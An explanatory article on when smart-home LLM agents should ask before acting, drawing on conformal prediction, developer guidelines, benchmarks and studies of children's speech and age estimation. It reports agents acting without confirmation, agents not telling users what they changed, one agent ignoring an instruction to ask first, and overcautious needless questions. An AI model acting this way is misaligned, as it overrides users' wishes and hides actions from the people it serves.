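*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with an LLM, in a system called KnowNo. The LLM proposes several next steps as a multiple-choice list and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then discards the unlikely ones. If one step is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might see a plastic bowl and a metal one. If both remain on the list, it asks which bowl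 the person means.

A developer could set up a household version in four steps:

1. Collect past requests for which the right response is known. Suppose there are 19.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the right response each time.
3. Sort these probabilities. For a target of 90%, take the second lowest as the cutoff.
4. For a new request, keep every response with a probability at or above the cutoff.

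Setting the cutoff at the second lowest probability keeps the right response in 18 cases out of 20, provided the new request is of the same kind as the 19 old ones. The probability of its right response is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the cutoff only if it takes one of the two lowest.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. For the volcano, the model gives 0.85 to a red light, 0.10 to a spoken eruption and 0.05 to the oven. Only the red light is above the cutoff, so the agent turns it on. For the castle gates, the model gives 0.70 to playing along, 0.25 to unlocking the door and 0.05 to turning on the hall light. Two responses are above the cutoff, so the agent asks.

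The method is attractive because its guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If the model often gives the right response a low score, the cutoff will be low too, and the agent will ask more questions. The guarantee also limits how often the agent acts wrongly without asking, since that can happen only when the method has discarded the right response and kept a single wrong one. With a 90% target, the method discards the right response in at most 10% of requests on average.

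But that 10% is a share of all requests, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts without asking on only a fifth of requests, up to half of those actions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each device separately. If 2% of requests concern the lock, the agent could mishandle all of them and still meet the target for the whole house.

The basic method also has no equivalent of H, so it counts an unnecessary red light and an open front door as equal errors. A related method, *conformal risk control*, limits the average loss instead of the number of errors, which would let a developer give the door more weight. The developer could also calibrate the lock separately and more strictly. But for an error rate of 0.4%, which matches the lock's threshold of 0.996, the developer would need data from at least 249 past unlock requests, each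 with a known right response. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by keeping every possible response, so the agent would always ask.

For whimsical requests, the most serious limitation is the assumption that new requests resemble those the developer collected to set the cutoff. A sample of everyday commands would include hardly any requests that mention castles or dragons, and a birthday party could produce more of them in an afternoon than the developer had collected in total. Buying a connected oven or updating the model would also make conditions different from those in which the developer set the cutoff.

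Even when the assumption holds, KnowNo leads to the right response only if that response is on the model's list and the person who answers the question chooses it. The method determines when to ask, so it can't protect a household if that person approves the wrong action by mistake.

### What developers tell their models

Developers of general-purpose models also give them written guidance on interpreting requests. This guidance covers many of the same trade-offs but contains no values for p or H.

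*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, which includes interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so substantial changes would be too liberal. With the volcano request, an overly literal agent would explain that kitchens can't erupt, and an overly liberal one would turn on the oven to add real heat.

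Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It doesn't define how uncertain Claude has to be before asking, so a remark about the Arctic that is 80% likely to be a request for heat might or might not count as ambiguous. The constitution also rejects the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe, and it says Claude should consider the wellbeing of people other than those it is acting for.

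On one view, good judgment is generally better than fixed rules, but rules make the most sense when errors are so harmful that predictable behaviour becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Both conditions seem to apply to a front-door lock. A rule never to unlock the door in response to a figurative request would occasionally lock a parent out, but the agent would no longer have to distinguish a 0.99 probability that unlocking is right from a 0.996 probability.

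In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI also asks models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. One misunderstanding it describes is an assistant deleting all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop." When an assistant can take actions and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes.

OpenAI's guidance on questions is close to Horvitz's rule. OpenAI tells models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and to look for the missing information elsewhere before asking the user. A household agent could read the thermometer before asking whether anyone is cold. OpenAI also suggests stating an assumption the user can correct, such as "I've made the lights red for your volcano," instead of asking a trivial question.

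Another passage is harder to apply to figurative requests. OpenAI says that a model doesn't need approval for actions that are logically necessary to fulfil a request, but should seek confirmation for those that go beyond what the request clearly implies. Unlocking the door is necessary if someone says "unlock the door". Turning up the heating isn't necessary when someone mentions the Arctic, since a blanket might do, so the agent should ask. But no particular action is necessary to turn a kitchen into a volcano, so on a strict reading the agent would have to ask even about a red light. For a lamp, it is more sensible to follow the advice against trivial questions and change the light without asking.

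These passages come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but none of the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerns asking questions or controlling side effects. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o had an overall compliance rate of 72%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking had a rate of 87%. Those rates cover the whole document, including guidance on tone, so they don't show how reliably either model asks before it acts.

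The *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI's preferred answer leaves the question open, because the user may be a child or a parent with a child listening. When models act, however, OpenAI tells them to assume the side effects are real, even in what seems to be a simulation, unless they are explicitly told otherwise. OpenAI wrote this with training and testing in mind, but it also suits pretend play, where the agent can go along with the story about the castle as long as it treats the lock as real.

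## How well current models judge when to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to ask when a request is unclear, but that guidance doesn't show what the models will do. *SMH-Bench* tests models in a simulated home on ambiguous requests, including the simile "the dining room feels like a steamer".

### 150 ambiguous requests

Researchers from the appliance maker Midea and four universities built a simulator called HomeEnv, created 1,100 tasks for it and ran 13 models on them. Of the tasks, 550 take place in small homes with five or six devices on average, 330 in homes with about 35, and 220 in a large home with 135. The devices include a smart lock and a built-in oven, which HomeBench and SimuHome lack. HomeEnv carries out the agent's commands and compares the result with a target state. An agent fails if it also changes a device it should have left alone.

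The 150 ambiguous requests fall into three equal groups. Some are complaints about a room, such as the steamer simile or "The room is too dark". Others announce an activity ("I am going to rest for a while"). The rest omit a detail, as in "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", which gives no cooking time. GPT-5 wrote the requests and the reference answers, and human annotators reviewed them.

Each request has an intended meaning that the agent can't see. In the dark-room example, the target is two lights at 80% brightness and a fully open curtain. An agent is unlikely to guess that combination, so in practice it has to ask. GPT-5 also judges the question and should reject it if it is too broad ("What do you want to do?") or asks for something the user has already said. Human experts agreed with GPT-5's verdicts on 98% of 200 sampled tasks.

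### Answering at once or checking the home first

The researchers tested every model in two settings. In the first, the model receives a full description of the home, including the state of each device, and must answer immediately. In the second, it starts with a list of rooms and devices and uses tools to look up the devices' states and send commands before it replies. The table shows the share of ambiguous requests that eight of the models handled correctly.

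| Model | Answers at once | Can query the home first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5 | 49.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

Twelve of the 13 models handled ambiguous requests better when they could query the home, and the average score rose from 62% to 81%. The gain was much larger than for most other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, improved by 19 points on ambiguous requests but by less than two points across the whole benchmark. MiniMax-M2.7 was the one model that didn't improve, but its score on plain commands to one device also fell, from 81% to 57%, so it probably had trouble with the tools rather than with ambiguity in particular.

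Larger homes were harder, especially for models that had to answer at once. Under that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 76% of ambiguous requests in small homes and 44% in medium-sized ones. When it could make queries first, it handled 93% and 87%. Reasoning before answering also helped. When the researchers turned reasoning off in DeepSeek-V3.2, its score on ambiguous requests fell by nine points in the first setting and six in the second.

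The researchers attribute the improvement to tools, which let a model fill in missing details and inspect the home. That is plausible, but the settings also differ in how a model asks a question. A model that answers at once has to label its output as a clarification or an execution and write it in a strict format. With tools, it can ask in an ordinary sentence, so some of the improvement may come from the easier format.

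### Needless questions and premature actions

A model can fail by asking when it should have acted or by acting when it should have asked. The researchers counted both errors across all 1,100 tasks for four models, in the setting where the models answer immediately.

| Model | Needless questions | Premature actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
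| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |

Most of the tasks are clear commands, so models have many more chances to ask needlessly than to act too soon, which makes GPT-5.4 look overcautious. If only the 150 ambiguous tasks called for a question, GPT-5.4 acted too soon on 17% of them and asked needlessly on 6% of the rest, compared with 31% and 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Acting too soon probably explains much of Sonnet's low score in this setting.

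The error categories for the other setting don't separate these two mistakes, but the researchers describe some individual failures. In one, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The model looked up the sensors, found that only some were available, and asked for confirmation without creating the automation. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though some households would want to know about the unavailable sensors.

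In another case, the agent already had the user's answer but ran out of tool calls before it could carry it out. The user had explained that the reception room should feel warm and welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The agent spent six of its ten permitted calls inspecting individual devices and had adjusted one light when it reached the limit.

### The rule in the prompt

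The prompts in both settings instruct the model to act if the context leaves only one device, function and value that fit the request, and to ask if there are several reasonable interpretations or a key detail is missing. Both prompts include a sample question about whether to cool the living room with the fan or the air conditioner, which is close to what a model might need to ask about the steamer.

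The scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows this rule, and the same model could behave differently in a product with a different prompt. When Seo and colleagues merely encouraged GPT-4.1 to ask when uncertain, it often failed to detect its own uncertainty.

The rule also ignores harm. In a home with one lock, "open the castle gates" may fit only one device, so a model that follows the rule could unlock the front door without asking. The same model would ask whether to use a fan or an air conditioner, although either would probably do. Horvitz's comparison of benefits and harms would favour asking before unlocking the door and, in many homes, choosing between the fan and the air conditioner without asking.

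An agent can ask a question that counts as correct on the benchmark and still miss the danger. In the oven example, the agent asks how long to heat the lunch, the user says five minutes, and the oven starts. The agent now has the heating time, but nobody has checked that the lunch is real or in the oven.

### Offering several interpretations

An agent can also offer the user a choice of interpretations. *Enhancing Smart Home Interaction through Multimodal Command Disambiguation* (Calò and De Russis, 2024) describes a system that does this with text or pictures. GPT-4 first decides whether two people could understand part of the command differently, given the devices in the home. If so, the system offers three interpretations and waits for the user to choose one. For "make the room cozier", it might show three pictures of the room with different lighting.

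Calò and De Russis tested the ambiguity detector on 55 commands, without training it on any of them. It agreed with human labels 70% of the time and mostly erred by labeling clear commands ambiguous. Calò and De Russis consider this better in a home than treating ambiguous commands as clear, but a family might disagree if they had to choose from a menu after many ordinary commands.

They also checked whether the choices were really different, since three versions of dim yellow light would give the user little to choose from. The model's captions varied significantly more when it was told to avoid overlapping meanings than when it wrote freely.

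Thirteen people aged 23 to 34 then tried the system with a fixed list of ambiguous commands in a fictional home. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the system's choices matched their intent and how effective those choices were.

| Choices offered as | Match with intent | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | 3.92 | 3.69 |
| Text | 3.88 | 4.04 |

The differences are too small to favour either pictures or text. Some participants found pictures better for conveying a mood, while others thought text could give more detail. One didn't listen to music when relaxing, so the system's idea of a relaxing room was far from theirs. Another wanted to pick more than one option. The study didn't include a version that acted immediately, so it can't show whether choosing was worth the extra step.

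The number of answers a clarifying question offers may also affect how satisfied people are with it. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that people using a search engine were less satisfied with questions that offered only two. Satisfaction was similar for larger numbers, and none was consistently best. These results may not apply to smart speakers, which have to read every choice aloud instead of showing a list that people can scan.

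The Torino system's main weakness with whimsical requests is its prompt for text choices, which tells the model to use only the devices in the room and their settings. If a user asks for a volcano, the system might offer red lights, a warmer thermostat or a hot oven, but not an eruption narrated aloud with no device changes. A menu for playful requests needs an option that changes no devices, and it should leave out the oven because a child may pick the most exciting item.

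### How many questions people will accept

Asking about every ambiguity would be tiresome because an assistant's first guess is often good enough. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that only about 23% of ambiguous requests to a commercial assistant needed a question. The share was about 11% when the assistant could not tell which of two intentions the user had, and 61% when the end of the sentence seemed to be missing.

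The researchers, who worked on Alexa at Amazon, used software to judge from the conversation whether each user was satisfied. They assumed that a question would have helped only if the user was dissatisfied. Their method treats all dissatisfaction the same, whether the assistant played the wrong song or misunderstood "Garage door", one of their examples, which could mean open it or close it.

People's patience with questions depends on what they are trying to do. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered a median of seven questions per product, and most stopped because they had found the product. People are unlikely to answer that many to turn on a lamp. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of agents that carry out long computer tasks, one participant said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.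 Participants were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate.

Failing to ask can also lead people to give up on an assistant. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), one person repeated a request a couple of times, then gave up and looked up the answer on a phone. But people rated the assistant's ability at 62.6 on average after failures caused by ambiguity, compared with 42.4 after it had carried out a request only partly as intended. This suggests that a wrong guess about a truly ambiguous request may reduce trust less than a mistake with a clear one, at least if the guess does no damage.

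Google presents questions as both a feature and a nuisance. In its launch announcement, *Gemini for Home*, the assistant asks about dietary restrictions and portion sizes before adding the ingredients for pad thai to a shopping list. Google's release notes for its Home products describe a change that helps "reduce unnecessary questions" by separating new commands from follow-ups. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that people can now end the conversation by answering a follow-up question with "Stop" or "No thanks".

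An AI assistant's questions can make people less careful, even when people like them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or arranging a smart lock installation. Half first answered two questions from an AI assistant about their preferences. Each person then reviewed three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

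| | Without questions | With questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Most participants said answering the assistant's questions took little extra effort. But they were more likely to accept a flawed recommendation if the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it concerned something else (43%). The recommendations followed their stated preferences in both cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked can make people feel understood and so less inclined to check.

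The same could happen with a household action plan. Suppose the agent asks whether the volcano should be red or orange, then proposes a plan that includes the light strip and the oven. The speaker, having just chosen the colour, may approve the plan without noticing the oven.

### Training models to ask

Besides prompts, *reinforcement learning* can control when a model asks a question. The model tries different responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained models this way on 25,000 artificial conversations, rewarding both when they asked and what they asked. The trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations, since a well-chosen question can save several rounds of correction.

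Later work rewards questions for the information they produce. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask whatever most reduces their uncertainty about the user's goal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, add the decision of whether to ask the user or look for the answer elsewhere.

The system generates *K* interpretations of the user's goal. It estimates a probability distribution *p*ₖ over the agent's possible next actions for each interpretation, then averages these distributions to get *p̄*. It then uses *entropy* (*H*), which is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

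- **Uncertainty about the user:** H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)
- **Uncertainty about the world:** average of H(pₖ)

If the first value is above a set threshold, the agent asks the user. If only the second is above its threshold, the agent looks up more information. Otherwise it acts.

"It's the Arctic in here" could mean that the speaker is cold, in which case the agent would certainly raise the heating, or that the speaker is playing at polar explorers, in which case it would certainly turn the lights blue. Averaging the two interpretations gives each action a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy within each interpretation is 0. The full 1 bit of uncertainty is therefore about the user and none is about the world, so the agent should ask.

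Now suppose the speaker is cold under both interpretations, but the agent doesn't know whether the heating is already at its maximum. Each distribution gives 0.5 to raising it and 0.5 to explaining that it can't go higher. All the entropies are 1 bit, so uncertainty about the user is 0 and uncertainty about the world is 1, which means the agent should read the thermostat.

Li and colleagues examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found that 89.1% of the missing information was available from the environment rather than from the user. With a small model as the agent, their system completed 28% of the tasks, about 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. The 89.1% may not carry over to homes, because an airline's database contains a customer's ticket number but no household sensor records whether someone is joking.

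The method can also miss an interpretation. If every interpretation the model generates for "open the castle gates" involves the front door, they all lead to the same action, so the measured uncertainty is 0 and the agent unlocks the door without asking. The method's thresholds are also the same for every device, unlike Horvitz's.

Training models to ask also has limits. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) taught models of 3 to 9 billion parameters when and how to ask, using simulated users who knew exactly what they wanted and answered accurately. The training also relied on human labels of which requests were ambiguous, so the models may work less well for groups who phrase things differently, which could include a family with its own private jokes.

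Other kinds of training can make agents less likely to check with the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports agents acting without confirmation after training, and warns that this could harm people who describe their needs less completely, often those with the least technical experience.

### Acting first and undoing it

An agent can act at once instead of asking, then tell the speaker what it has done and offer to undo it. This suits a game because the volcano appears immediately, and saying "No, redder!" is easier than choosing a colour in advance. But it works only if the agent can restore the previous state and someone notices when the change should be undone.

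Restoring the previous state takes some preparation. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes according to whether and how they can be reversed. Their experiments with files, databases and web browsers show that recovery depends on what the software saved beforehand and what has changed since. The same applies to a lamp. An agent that didn't record the lamp's original brightness of 40% can turn it off but can't restore that setting. If someone has dimmed the lamp since, going back to 40% would override their choice.

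Some *SMH-Bench* tasks test this kind of correction. In one, the agent has changed the direction of a bedroom fan, and the user then says not to adjust that room and to turn on the fan in the boy's room. The agent passes only if it both restores the first fan's direction and turns on the second fan. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 88.5% of the tasks in the wider category, which covers several kinds of conversational follow-up.

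Agents may also fail to mention what they have done. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted more readily when an action was reversible. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A family can't use an undo option if they don't know the agent has changed the heating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an undo button for each reversible action, and a clear warning when an action can't be undone.

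Even a correct and reversible action can damage trust if the user wanted to approve it first. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 people accounts of an agent's behaviour over a week. In one, a user had told the agent always to ask before adding study sessions to a calendar. The agent later added a suitable session without asking and reported it. Across such accounts, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started again. This is strong evidence against ignoring a request to ask first, but weaker evidence about families who have expressed no preference.

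*Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of how people update an AI system's memory, favours showing users the effects of a change before making it. In a home, the agent could say "That would unlock the front door" and wait. The speaker might then notice a mistake they would have missed if the agent had asked "Shall I open the gates?"

None of these experiments compared acting first with asking first on household devices, so the recommendations below are inferred from what each device does. They apply when the agent is fairly sure, but not certain, how to interpret a figurative request.

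| Action | What undoing it can't repair | Better approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a light's colour or brightness | A moment of the wrong light, unless it wakes someone | Act first |
| Raise the heating | The time the room takes to cool | Make a small change first, or ask |
| Start a robot vacuum | A spill or toy that it has already run over | Ask first |
| Turn an oven on | Damage to anything left inside | Ask first |
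| Turn an oven off | A spoiled cake | Act first if there may be danger |
| Unlock a door | Someone having already come in or gone out | Ask first, or leave it locked |

The two oven entries show that a single setting for each device would be too crude, because the direction of the change also matters. An action plan can also mix safe and dangerous steps. If the agent's plan for a volcano includes both the light strip and the oven, it can turn the strip red immediately and leave the oven off. If the speaker is delighted with the red light, the agent doesn't need to ask about the oven.

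## Requests that come from children

The person delighted with the red kitchen may be a six-year-old who next asks the agent to open the castle gates. To respond well, the agent needs to know whether the speaker is a child, is pretending, and is allowed to operate the lock. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as four versions of "Open the castle gates, the dragon is coming" illustrate.

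| Speaker | Pretending? | Allowed to unlock the door? | Good response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A four-year-old in a cushion castle | Yes | No | Continue the story and leave the lock alone |
| The same child, when Grandma has just rung the bell | No, despite the wording | No | Leave the lock alone and tell an adult that someone is at the door |
| An eleven-year-old whose parents let her open the door for her brother | No | Yes | Check that she means the front door, then unlock it |
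| A father playing the dragon game | Yes | Yes | Continue the story and leave the lock alone |

An agent that unlocked the door for any adult would open it during the father's game. If it refused every child, the eleven-year-old's brother would have to wait outside.

### What children use assistants for, and what they think they are

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, gave questionnaires to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools and interviewed 28 children, some as young as six, in small groups. Of those who filled in the questionnaire, 92% had a smart speaker at home, usually an Alexa. Of the uses they selected, 40% were music, 20% asking questions, 12% jokes and 6% stories. Interviewees also mentioned controlling lights.

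Hardly any of the children thought the speaker was human, and 82% called it artificial intelligence, but they were much less sure what that meant. When asked if it had feelings, 28% said yes and 37% said maybe. A third thought it could make decisions, and another 40% weren't sure. Most (79%) thought it was smart. One boy explained quite accurately how Alexa looks up "kitchen lights" and switches them on, while another child believed that people at computers listened to each request and typed something in.

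These beliefs matter when a child plays near a connected oven. A child who thinks a clever listener controls the oven could assume the listener will recognize a game or refuse to do anything dangerous. The child would then feel as free to make a pretend request as the dinner guest who orders roast unicorn.

The children answered in 2022, before LLM assistants reached many homes, and the schools weren't in deprived areas. The researchers relied on the children's own reports and didn't watch them use the speakers. But several interviewees noticed that the speaker seemed to understand their parents better than it understood them, a problem that recordings confirm.

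### What children do when a request fails

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, gave Alexa speakers to families in Germany who had never owned one, and analysed five weeks of logs from nine of the families. The families had 11 children aged 6 to 11. For every 100 requests, a family gave up on about 11 failed exchanges and fixed about two.

In one exchange, a boy asked what he could do with his mom and sister. Alexa transcribed the question correctly but didn't respond. A woman, presumably his mother, then tried three shorter versions until "events in" and the name of the city worked. In another exchange, two children asked which animal was the most agile. At different points Alexa transcribed the German word for "most agile" as "most venomous", "longest" and "most beloved", and answered those questions instead of the one the children had asked.

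When a spoken request fails, younger children mostly repeat it. Cheng, Yen and colleagues (2018) observed this by accident in *Why Doesn't It Work?*. They lent 14 children aged three to five a tablet game played by saying "quack" to a cartoon duck, but their recording software took over the microphone, so the game could not detect speech. In 107 recordings made at home, the children repeated themselves 79% of the time, changed their volume 63% of the time, and varied the word or its pronunciation 34% of the time. When the game's instructions were to say quack out loud, one child shouted "QUACK OUT LOUD!" The children asked a parent to take over in only six recordings, although parents were present or involved in more than half.

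Mavrina and colleagues found that rewording was more common than repetition, perhaps because the children in their study were older and Alexa's wrong answers helped them see what to change. They detected no effect of age on how people tried to fix a failed request, but nine families are too few to rule one out.

Rewording is a particular problem for playful requests because it can remove the signs of play. Suppose the agent answers the castle gates request with "I can't find a device called castle gates". The child learns that the agent needs a device name and tries "open the gates", then "open the door", then "open the front door". Taken alone, the last attempt is a plain command with no sign of a game. A parent who helps by supplying the right words can have the same effect. The agent therefore needs to interpret each new attempt together with the earlier ones, even if the fixed matcher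 could handle the latest one alone.

Children also use the language of pretend play when they are serious. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three talking soft toys that run on LLMs. The command to switch a toy off was "go to sleep". One boy told a toy "Go to bed", then asked it to do so "for like two seconds", and later complained that it hadn't listened "like 26 million times". He and another boy also told a toy "Stop. You're arrested". They really wanted it to stop talking, and a system that treated the sentence only as pretend play would have missed the request.

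### Keeping the castle gates shut

Current AI toys are poor at pretend play even when they have no devices to control. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project on children up to the age of five, which found that these toys struggle with social and pretend play and misunderstand children. Dezeen (2026) reports that the toy in the study, Gabbo, repeatedly blocked these kinds of play.

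Dangol and colleagues, who also used Gabbo, recorded examples of this. When a boy said he was in college and the toy was in pre-K, the toy accepted contradictory roles and kept offering fun and games. When children asked for a story to continue, it sometimes went back to asking what they would like to do today. It also failed to recognize teasing. When asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it replied warmly that its favourite candy was the child. The study was small, adults were present, and all three toys came from one company. But an agent that can't keep track of pretend roles may also have trouble remembering that the gates in a game are made of cushions.

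For the castle gates, the agent could say, "The guards have spotted the dragon! The front door is staying locked. Who's going to defend the walls?" This accepts the scene and gives the child something to do next, so the child has less reason to ask again in plainer words. The reply also calls the real door by its ordinary name. "The gates creak open" would be more dramatic, but the child might then try to open the front door.

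If the child answers "No, the real door, Grandma's here!", the request is serious. That doesn't mean a four-year-old is allowed to open the door, so the agent should call an adult.

The child should also be able to end the game easily. The toys kept talking when children wanted them to stop, and a household agent that did the same could also leave the kitchen lights red. "Go to bed", "stop" and "you're arrested" should all end the story and restore any lights the agent changed for the game.

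### How often software mishears a child

Researchers measure speech recognition by *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software replaces, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. If a child shouts "Don't open the door" and the software transcribes it as "open the door", it has left out one of the four words, so the error rate is 25%, but the transcript means the opposite of what the child said.

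Speech recognition error rates for children vary widely with age and surroundings. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites one collection of recordings on which the word error rate was 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. On recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the rates were 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children, and were highest for the youngest. A rate can exceed 100% because the software may add words that nobody said.

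Language and training also affect error rates. OpenAI's Whisper, without adaptation to children, has had error rates between 9.4% and 43% on Dutch child speech, according to *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026). *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) covers children reading aloud in Bambara, a West African language. Extra training cut the error rate for children under ten from 56% to 29%, but the system still made far fewer errors with older children.

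Developers can partly make up for a bad transcript by matching it to the known command that sounds or looks most similar. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) describes such methods for a programming tool, where they can recover a mispronounced instruction. In a home where the agent controls a lock, the same methods could turn a garbled line from a child's game into a valid command. An agent could use loose matching for lamps but require a clean transcript for the lock.

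### How well software recognizes a child's voice

Software can try to check who is speaking by comparing the voice with a stored sample. It can mistakenly accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and making the test stricter reduces the first mistake but increases the second. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the setting where the two rates are equal.

*An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (Zheng, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares a system trained on adults, the same system after further training on children, and a combination that first estimates whether a voice belongs to a child or an adult.

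| Equal error rate | Kindergartners | Tenth graders | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on adults | 30.7% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on children | 8.9% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Combined system | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

A system that works almost perfectly for parents can therefore be nearly useless for telling a five-year-old from a classmate. Training it on children's speech helps a great deal but makes it worse with adults, and the combined system avoids most of that loss. Even an error rate of 8.9% is high for a lock. The children were also reading from a script, which is easier for the software to handle than speech during a game. In *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (2026), with children and adults talking over background babble, the best system had an average equal error rate of 15.4%.

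If the agent confuses two siblings, the younger one may get the older one's permissions, and if it fails to recognize the eleven-year-old, she can't let her brother in. The kindergarten figures come from comparing children of about the same age, so they don't show how often an agent would mistake a child for a parent, which is the more dangerous error.

### How well software estimates a child's age

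Estimating age seems simpler, since the agent doesn't need a stored sample of anyone's voice. The child-or-adult detector in Zheng and colleagues' combined system correctly classified 99.6% of the children's recordings and 95.0% of the adults'. Those results may overstate its accuracy, because the children's speech came from a research collection and the adults' from YouTube, and differences in the recordings could have helped the detector separate them. That might also explain why it correctly classified nearly everyone up to tenth grade, even though its training stopped at sixth grade and older teenagers sound much more like adults.

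General-purpose models that process audio directly do far worse. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children aged 5 to 11 to models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia and asked whether each speaker was over 13. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers were an incorrect "yes", depending on the model and the recordings. Every model that answered also placed some of the children over 18.

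OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview made far more errors on shorter recordings. It was wrong in 2.5% of its answers when given about 30 seconds of speech from children aged roughly 8 to 11, and in 42.5% when the researchers cut the same recordings to six seconds. A request like "Open the castle gates, the dragon is coming" is even shorter, taking about three seconds to say.

Agents have more trouble recognizing children from a transcript alone. Without the audio, the Google and OpenAI models each judged more than half of these children to be over 13. An LLM that receives only text, as in Home Assistant's pipeline, shouldn't guess ages at all.

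Children who keep trying are more likely to get past an age check. In recordings with added background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly classified a child as over 13 only 6.1% of the time. But when it was asked 27 times about each child, it classified 68% of the children as over 13 at least once. A preschooler who keeps saying "quack" to a silent duck would probably also ask more than once for a locked door to be opened. The agent should therefore not treat each attempt as a new chance to pass the age check.

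The developer must also decide what the product does when a model declines to guess. On the six-second recordings, the OpenAI model answered only about a third of the time. A product that assumed the speaker was a child after every refusal would mistake 14.7% of these children for over-13s, compared with 80.1% if it assumed the speaker was an adult. For an oven or a lock, the first policy is clearly better, although some adults will have to use the switch or the key. The study can't show how many because it included no adults, which also means that a model that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly.

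Stewart and colleagues found that requiring both a "yes" to the question about 13 and an estimated age of at least 13 brought errors below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. With repeated attempts, though, 23.6% of the children in one of those combinations still passed at least once.

Some failures had nothing to do with the models' judgment. A faulty software library scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini, but Gemini still described them as the resonant voices of mature adults. It estimated an average age of 36.8 for children aged 5 to 10, and no error message appeared. A lock that relied on those estimates to identify adults would have opened for most of the children.

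Even a perfect age estimate would answer only the first of the three questions. American privacy law gives extra protection to children under 13, and several European rules use 18 as the threshold, but neither age determines whether a particular child may use the oven. A careful ten-year-old may have permission to bake, and a fourteen-year-old may have recently lost that permission.

### The privacy cost, and a way to reduce it

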